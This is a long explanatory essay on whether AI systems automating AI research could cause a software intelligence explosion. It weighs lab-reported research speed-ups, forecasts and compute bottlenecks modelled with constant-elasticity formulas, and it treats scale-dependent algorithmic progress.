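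Despite these results, AI may still be useful for open-ended research. A flawed draft may save a researcher a lot of time, even if the researcher has to finish it. METR also tested public models, and Mowshowitz notes that companies have stronger ones they have not released. But if AI needs an expert to choose the idea and correct the result, the expert's time still limits progress, as in the 80% example.

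### Why checkable tasks are easier

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score a very large number of attempts. A computer can test whether a program works, often within seconds, and can measure how much a change speeds up a calculation. A decision to pursue a new research direction may take months to produce results, and even then nobody can be sure how much the decision contributed to them. Developers can train models on human opinions of such decisions, but those opinions are slower to collect and less reliable than automatic scores.

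Automatic checks also help after training. If a model has a 50% chance of success at a task and each attempt is independent, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one correct answer, which a reliable check can identify. But if a project requires four such tasks in a row and nobody can tell whether each step is correct, the chance that all four are right is about 6%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the contrast remains.

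Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for acceleration in AI capabilities. Progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. It had not clearly sped up on a fourth, which tests models without external tools, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A problem's difficulty matters less than whether a computer can check the answer, and AI has proved some theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

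Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work such as making finished models cheaper to run, where a company can quickly measure the result, and less with the basic design of models, where testing an idea costs more. They warn that such uneven help could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if that process comes to need almost no compute. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

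Progress on the checkable parts of AI research could therefore accelerate for a while without starting an intelligence explosion. For the acceleration to last, AI would also have to improve at the remaining parts, quickly enough that they don't take up most of the research time.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have started to publish figures on their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to increase by less because research has many potential bottlenecks. People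 still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

The amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers results as well as usage. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models METR has tested succeed about half the time on tasks roughly ten times as long.

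*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this gap undermines many forecasts. Naam compared task lengths at 80% success instead of 50%, estimating horizons from METR's data and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. These horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's estimate, the most advanced models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam compares this with internal horizons that work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

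An 80% success rate may be too strict a standard for everyday work. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible as described, no model can reach it, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. OpenAI's figures also suggest that task length is not the main reason for failure, since success falls only to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, from 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes. Unclear instructions or missing background could make agents fail at both short and long tasks.

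Anthropic's earliest figures came from asking staff. The forum user wunan quotes an Anthropic system card, a document published with a new model, in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times and an average of more than three. wunan doubts these numbers because earlier METR research found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) likewise thought that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

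Code output is a more objective measure but can also be misleading. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and every useful result needs coding and other work in fixed proportion. Even instant coding could then at most double their output of useful code, as a commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa explained. If a company's code output much more than doubles, either AI is helping with the other work too, or the company is writing code it would previously have considered not worth the time. Another commenter described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

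METR's investigation at Anthropic tried to avoid these problems by looking at results (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main public measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

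When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested this was either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The result also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

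METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra progress, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast. That speedup would require AI to have taken over at least 44% of the work, assuming that progress is proportional to the work done. The share would have to be higher if a shortage of compute for experiments also holds progress back.

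That contribution is large but comes mostly from AI working with people. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had by mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

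Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This would be the most significant finding for a software explosion, but it rests largely on material that Anthropic redacted. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of the public data would also fit slower progress than METR estimates, since one of its alternative analyses put the acceleration at only 1.1 times.

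### Is the feedback strong enough?

For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up the search for the next by enough. Cunningham and colleagues break this feedback into three steps:

1. More capable AI makes research more productive.
2. More productive research makes algorithms more efficient.
3. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable.

This method multiplies three estimates, each of how strongly one step responds to the one before. If the product is above one, progress can keep accelerating without more people or compute, and if it is below one, progress gradually slows unless these inputs grow. This condition also works when AI does only part of the research, whereas the earlier condition on r assumed that AI does all of it.

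Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point rise makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, productivity doubles about every eight points, compared with about every five at 15%. Because the three responses multiply, the feedback has about 60% of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

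Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough, tentative calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. Engineers' reports tend to be too high, so the true gain may be less than 9%. But 9% is an average and the gain per point has been rising, so it may be higher, and closer to the threshold, for the latest models. The threshold is also uncertain. If research improved algorithms about 1.7 times as effectively as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a gain of 9% per point would already reach it. The estimates of annual software progress they list range from threefold to tenfold, and moving from the lowest to the highest would alone roughly double the estimated return on research.

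Better data from the companies could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much of the companies' research spending goes to running AI models. They also ask companies to publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. That share would show directly whether AI is taking over the creative part of research or mainly speeding up the engineering.

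### Forecasts

The acceleration in 2026 surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment.

Several forecasters have since brought their dates forward. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the one with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65%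 chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends on how much of that speed-up comes from AI and whether it will continue. A doubled pace is good evidence that AI can do a large part of current research, but weaker evidence that it will soon do the rest, because the remaining work includes the kind of choices and judgements that models made badly in METR's tests. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and got similar dates. On his projection, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it by the end of that year.

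Time horizons give later dates for very long tasks. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will succeed half the time at tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) by September 2027, and at year-long tasks by October 2028. Those dates assume that real research is as easy for AI as METR's checkable tasks. If horizons on real research were shorter by a constant factor of 33, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI, AI would still reach each milestone, but about 18 months later.

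The objection would be stronger if the gap were widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving at research as well as how much it can already do. But four months at one company is a short record, and OpenAI's researchers were giving their agents increasingly complex tasks over the year. When people assign harder tasks as soon as agents can manage the easier ones, the success rate can stay almost flat while the agents improve.

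## Compute for experiments

An AI system that could do every part of a researcher's job would still have to test its ideas. Theory rarely predicts how a change to a neural network will affect its abilities, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare the results. These experiments need chips, and in a software explosion the number of chips is fixed. Past some point, extra researchers would spend their time waiting for results.

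Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week. If its workforce grows tenfold and proposes 1,000, 900 have to wait. The company still gains something, because it can pick the 100 most promising, design each one better and stop the failures early. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines an optimist who replies that progress would stay very fast even after researchers had made all these efficiency gains. The sceptic answers that progress would then slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last and researchers would have no efficiency gains left to free up compute for them.

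For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought asked some AI researchers how much abundant AI labour would speed up their field. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so extra labour would not bring enormous gains.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine:

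Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. All three equal one today, so L = 10 means ten times today's labour. The weight α, between zero and one, is the importance of compute relative to labour at today's levels. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ = 1, they are interchangeable, and when ρ is negative, neither can make up for a lasting shortage of the other. Economists also express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below one when ρ is negative.

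If compute stays at one while labour grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace of progress approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling as labour grows.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
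| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's pace | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

The case of ρ = −1 with equal weights is Amdahl's law again, with experiments in place of human work.

Davidson was replying to an essay from Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch acknowledged that no good estimate existed for AI research, but argued that a value like this would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates of ρ in general, which implies ceilings of between about 2 and 100.

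Forethought uses equal weights throughout and treats α as less important than ρ, but the last column of the table shows that the weights matter a great deal. Company spending gives a rough guide to the weights because, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, a company that spends efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its effect on output. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If nearly all the rest is compute, compute's weight is closer to two-thirds than to a half, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to below 8.

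Acceleration also ends well before progress reaches the ceiling. With equal weights and ρ = 0, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 1.4, so returns to research, r, have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The central estimate of r for language models was 1.89. When ρ is negative, the threshold is 1 + L^|ρ|, where L is labour as a multiple of today's, so it rises as labour grows. Forethought's forecast of an explosion began with the equivalent of 900 times today's labour. At that level, with ρ = −0.2, the threshold is 4.9. Research would jump to about ten times its earlier pace, then slow down unless r exceeded 4.9.

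### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Forethought accepts that compute could limit progress but doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI. The underlying studies often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. In a software explosion it would change by a factor of many thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust an estimate of −0.4, but a much weaker reason to prefer a value near zero, because the formula is equally untested with that value.

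Studies of longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, with ρ close to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because a business can't make good use of many extra workers at first, but in time people invent methods that suit the new mix of labour and equipment. Forethought thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. However, businesses usually buy new equipment while they reorganise, whereas AI researchers would have to test their new methods on the chips they already had. Forethought also mentions an extreme case in which AIs replace compute altogether by doing an experiment's arithmetic mentally, but calls this infeasible in practice. Since the AIs themselves run on chips, this would use far more compute than it saved.

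Manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. If better researchers learn more from each experiment, their talent has the same effect as extra compute and raises the ceiling on the pace of progress. A team that needed a third as many experiments for each discovery would triple that ceiling.

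AI seems to be getting better at choosing what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared research decisions made by its models with those made by people. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A sceptic can reply that good judgement saves only a limited number of experiments. Once a team runs only the most informative ones, getting even smarter will not save many more.

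Forethought lists its reasons in roughly ascending order of importance. The last is that AI needs only one route to improvement that avoids compute-heavy experiments. For example, researchers might give finished models better tools or have models produce training data for their successors. A shortage of compute for the other routes would then not matter. But developers have to run a model many times to learn whether a new tool helps, and producing data also takes compute. The route would also have to keep yielding improvements, because one that stopped after a tenfold gain would produce only a short burst of progress.

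Forethought chooses its range for ρ by judging which ceilings on the speed of software progress are plausible. At ρ = −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI software improve six times as fast as it does today. Forethought considers any ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and doubts ceilings below 30, given how much such researchers could gain by shrinking experiments, optimising every piece of code and coming up with better ideas. It therefore places ρ between −0.2 and 0. Forethought bases this judgement on thinking through the possible savings and on conversations with AI researchers, and says a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

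In that range, Forethought expects compute to make little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. The difference is already considerable when labour has grown a thousandfold, with progress at about 10 times today's pace if ρ = −0.2 and 32 times if ρ = 0. When labour has grown a hundred-thousandfold, progress is about 20 times today's pace if ρ = −0.2 and 316 times if ρ = 0.

Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. For this estimate, an explosion means a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. If software efficiency now triples each year, progress would have to average more than ten times today's pace. A 32-fold ceiling on the speedup would allow that, but a ceiling of 5.7 or 7.6 would not. If efficiency already improves tenfold a year, five times today's pace would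 be enough, and even the lower ceilings would not quite rule out an explosion.

### Do only large experiments count?

The formula's ceiling depends on holding one input fixed, and Forethought argues that the relevant input is the number of experiments rather than compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute as last year, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. Labour and experiments would then both grow as software improved, and there would be no ceiling.

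Sceptics answer that researchers move their experiments to newer models as algorithms improve. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a company wants to test it at close to full scale before committing to a training run of several months. Suppose such a test takes 1% of the compute of the largest run. When a new algorithm doubles efficiency, the company uses the gain to train a more capable model. The largest run therefore uses as much compute as before, and so does each test. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many of these tests, however good the algorithms become.

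Researchers could ease the compute constraint by learning more from smaller tests. If a test at 0.1% of full scale taught them as much as one at 1% does now, they could run ten times as many with the same compute. For the number of tests to keep up with a growing AI workforce, they would have to predict the behaviour of the largest models from tests at ever smaller fractions of full scale. Nobody knows how small the tests can get and still support such predictions.

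Forethought also notes that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer experiments at close to full scale. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it has.

This is strong evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which progress is proportional to the number of large tests. But the number of researchers and the compute for smaller experiments also grew enormously over those ten years, which together may have made up for the missing large tests. In a software explosion, that compute would stop growing. Estimates of the rate of software progress also differ so widely that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

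### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how these companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company doubles its compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves, σ is one. If compute per researcher more than doubles, σ is above one, and labour can replace compute well enough to avoid a ceiling.

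The first model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

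The two models give different results because they use different prices for the same purchases. Suppose the cost of a calculation halves relative to wages, while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment of fixed size now costs half as much relative to wages, but one at the scale of the largest run costs five times as much. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first model, compute had become cheaper and the companies bought much more of it, which suggests that it could replace labour. In the second, its price had risen and they still spent a larger share on it, which suggests that they could not do without it.

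The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of one part research compute to three parts training compute to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's close fit to the data is partly automatic. Taken literally, a fixed number of large experiments and a σ of zero would have given the companies no reason to hire more researchers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2022 to 2024.

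The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe this result as similar to the others, but a σ below one implies a ceiling on the pace of progress. The data can't distinguish 0.89 from one, however, and with equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 would be more than 300 times today's pace.

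A sample of 27 observations from four companies is too small to settle the question. Compute became cheaper and training runs grew larger throughout the period, so their effects are hard to separate. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute per researcher also rose rapidly in the data, whereas in a software explosion it would fall as more and more researchers shared a fixed amount of compute.

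In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below one rules out endless acceleration unless research would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible. Acceleration could still happen temporarily, before compute became the limit. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still described the findings as inconclusive and cited no later estimate.

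### Where the chips go now

Companies use most of their research compute for experiments and other preparatory work. Before the final training run, they run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test which ideas work, and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for this preparatory work and 10% for final training runs. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

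These figures leave little room to find more compute for experiments within the research budget. A company that already spends 90% of that budget on experiments could increase its experiment compute by only a ninth if it cancelled every final run. Using the chips that serve customers would help more. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If all the rest went to research, Anthropic could expand its research compute by at most half by giving up its customers, and it would lose the income that pays for the chips.

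AI systems that do research are also starting to compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

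Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't settle whether compute is already a constraint. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But Anthropic is still adding chips, so the finding is weak evidence about a company that has stopped adding them. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out a role for experiment compute, which is separate.

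In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the constant-elasticity formula with ρ = 0. If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. Without the extra compute, progress would be only 1.46 times as fast. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the combined gain, which would reduce AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%.

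This calculation is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on how much its research compute actually grew. If its compute grew less than the calculation assumes, AI deserves more of the credit. The weights come from Ryan Greenblatt, who discussed reports of a fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having all the staff work four times as fast. With these weights, even a fourfold speedup of all staff would make progress only 2.1 times as fast on a fixed stock of chips.

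### An experiment to measure the bottleneck

More detailed company data would improve estimates like Whitfill and Wu's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. Several years of such figures could replace the assumption of a fixed ratio. But companies choose their own mix of labour and compute, so it is hard to tell from their records what would have happened with a different mix.

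A randomised trial could. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, and using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. Their answers could show how much weight compute has today, but they would reveal little about ρ. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises the pace by 1.33 times at ρ = −1 and 1.41 times at ρ = 0, and no manager could tell these apart. Much larger changes are necessary:

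| Labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |

A trial could give many teams of AI agents the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a language model to a set standard. It would randomly assign each team an amount of labour and an amount of compute for experiments, with the largest amount of labour up to 1,000 times the smallest. The compute used to run the agents would be counted separately. Some teams should get faster or more capable agents rather than more agents, because members of a large team may repeat each other's work, which could be mistaken for a shortage of compute.

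To find out whether the discoveries work in large models, the organisers could then test each team's best ideas in training runs 100 and 10,000 times larger than the experiments that produced them. If ideas from the smallest experiments kept their advantage, Forethought would be right that researchers can avoid the bottleneck by testing at small scale. If only ideas from the larger experiments did, a fixed stock of chips would limit how many useful ideas a company could confirm, no matter how many researchers proposed them.

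Few organisations could afford the largest runs, although a leading developer could build some of the tests into training it already planned. The trial could distinguish a ρ of −0.4 from one of −0.2, and so show whether a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 5 or 10 times as fast. Distinguishing −0.1 from 0 would be harder, because the expected speed-ups from the same increase are 18-fold and 32-fold and teams' results would vary widely. The outcomes for these two values differ greatly only after labour has grown far beyond what a trial could test.

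## Compute for training and the cost of more hardware

A fixed stock of chips limits both the size of the largest training run and the number of experiments. Some software improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. If many past gains were like this, part of the measured progress in software resulted from buying more chips and would end when the buying ended.

### Gains that grow with scale

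In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of language model from scratch and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The older kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The newer kind, the transformer, can refer back directly to any earlier word. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all of today's leading models are transformers.

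An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16. The transformer's design was the same in both cases, so using thirty times more compute made its advantage over the LSTM four times as large. That is a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute.

Later improvements to the transformer saved much less compute. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them, including changes to how the network tracks the order of words. Separate tests implied that together the four would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.4, but the actual factor was 1.3 and barely grew with scale.

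The other change that depended strongly on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a company with 100 times as much compute would make its model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. The "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, would increase both about tenfold. The two rules work almost equally well in small runs, but the older one wastes more and more compute as runs grow.

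Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 2 × 10^23 operations, their figure for a leading model of 2025:

| Change | Efficiency gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 846 times |
| New balance between model size and data | nearly 10 times |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.5 times |
| Total | 21,400 times |

The first two changes account for 91% of the total, measured in doublings. Everything else comes to about 12% a year from 2017 to 2025.

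Scale may matter even more than this. The largest item under "everything else" is the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times that grew with compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few breakthroughs like the transformer produced most of the past efficiency gains, and progress looked steady because training runs grew steadily. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute those gains mostly to many small changes.

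The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the estimate for 2025 extends the trends by at least five orders of magnitude. In a revised analysis, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360 times, about half their earlier figure of 6,930. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two trends' slopes by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

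### The effect on returns to research

Forethought uses the same work to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have improved 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. That is about half as many doublings, and most of them come from the switch to the transformer, which can't be repeated.

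If larger training runs produced half of the measured doublings in efficiency, then with a fixed stock of chips, the returns to research, r, are half as high as they seemed.

| Basis of the estimate | r | Each doubling takes | r if half the gains came from scale | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's 2025 forecast | 1.2 | 11% less time | 0.6 | 59% more time |
| Language models, central estimate | 1.89 | 28% less | 0.95 | 4% more |
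| Software that improves tenfold a year | 2.7 | 35% less | 1.35 | 16% less |

In the first row, if the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes less than four months at r = 1.2 and more than three years at r = 0.6. Halving r makes progress slow down instead of accelerate whenever the original estimate is between one and two, as many estimates for AI are.

But a full halving is probably too large a cut for the first row. Forethought had already lowered its r from 3 to 1.7 because a fixed stock of chips would rule out new ideas that come from working at larger scales, so halving the final figure counts part of the same effect twice. The share of one half also depends on holding compute at 10^18 operations. A company that stopped adding compute today would be fixed at a far higher level, where nobody has measured how much new algorithms gain from scale.

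In his essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho argues that earlier forecasts of an explosion made two errors. Many assumed that software improves threefold a year, whereas Ho's best guess of tenfold would make r several times larger. But they also credited all the progress to research. Forethought's forecast, for example, has only two inputs, research labour and compute for experiments, and Ho knew of no model that counted larger training runs as a cause of software progress.

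The second error worries Ho more. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but not strong enough to rule out an explosion. He gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Forethought put the chance of an improvement of the same size at 10% to 40%.

### Progress without larger runs

Models have recently improved a great deal without much growth in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet in mid-2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies now publish so little about training that a larger run may have gone undisclosed. But Ho also thinks recent progress owed little to growth in training compute, and credits better data for much of it.

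This is good evidence that models can improve without growth in total training compute. It is weaker evidence that they could keep improving on a permanently fixed stock of chips, because developers were moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute can leave the total almost unchanged if it starts from a small share, but such increases can't be repeated many times. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had scaled up to use the available compute.

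Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. Training can't reward a model until some of its attempts succeed, and Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning likely does depend on scale, but knows of no study that has measured this properly.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the direction of past research could explain the pattern. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would pay off in larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of runs of the same size, as university laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

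The suggestion is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of compute and algorithm quality. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until compute grows too. In that case, AI researchers on fixed hardware could develop many excellent algorithms but be unable to use them.

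Ho considers other ways round the limit, such as finding many improvements that work at every scale, or a new design that brings large gains at the current scale. Ho thinks these would be hard to find, because otherwise people would probably have found them already, but accepts that far better researchers might succeed.

Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought argues that each new scale of compute opens up a new set of possible algorithms. If AI took over research soon after a large expansion of hardware, it might find many good ideas that nobody could test before. The past record would then be a poor guide to how much progress a fixed stock of chips could support, and might overstate or understate it. The effect would be strongest just after the expansion, because the new ideas would eventually run out.

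A company can also make its models cheaper to run, which gives it more AI researchers without a larger training run. Genewein and colleagues estimate this kind of progress at about threefold a year for openly available models. But more researchers help only if they keep finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human experts continued to bring gains. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback through cheaper AI labour is currently weak.

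### Money, chips, energy and sites

If progress still requires larger training runs, their expense becomes a barrier, which Genewein and colleagues call resource demand. They think it may become a major bottleneck if progress relies on scaling alone, but not if better algorithms drive it. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this distinction less clear, since some algorithmic progress appears only at larger scale.

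Buying more chips may not be enough either. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and Genewein and colleagues warn that slow memory and connections can leave them idle. Each added chip then helps less until engineers develop better ways to connect them.

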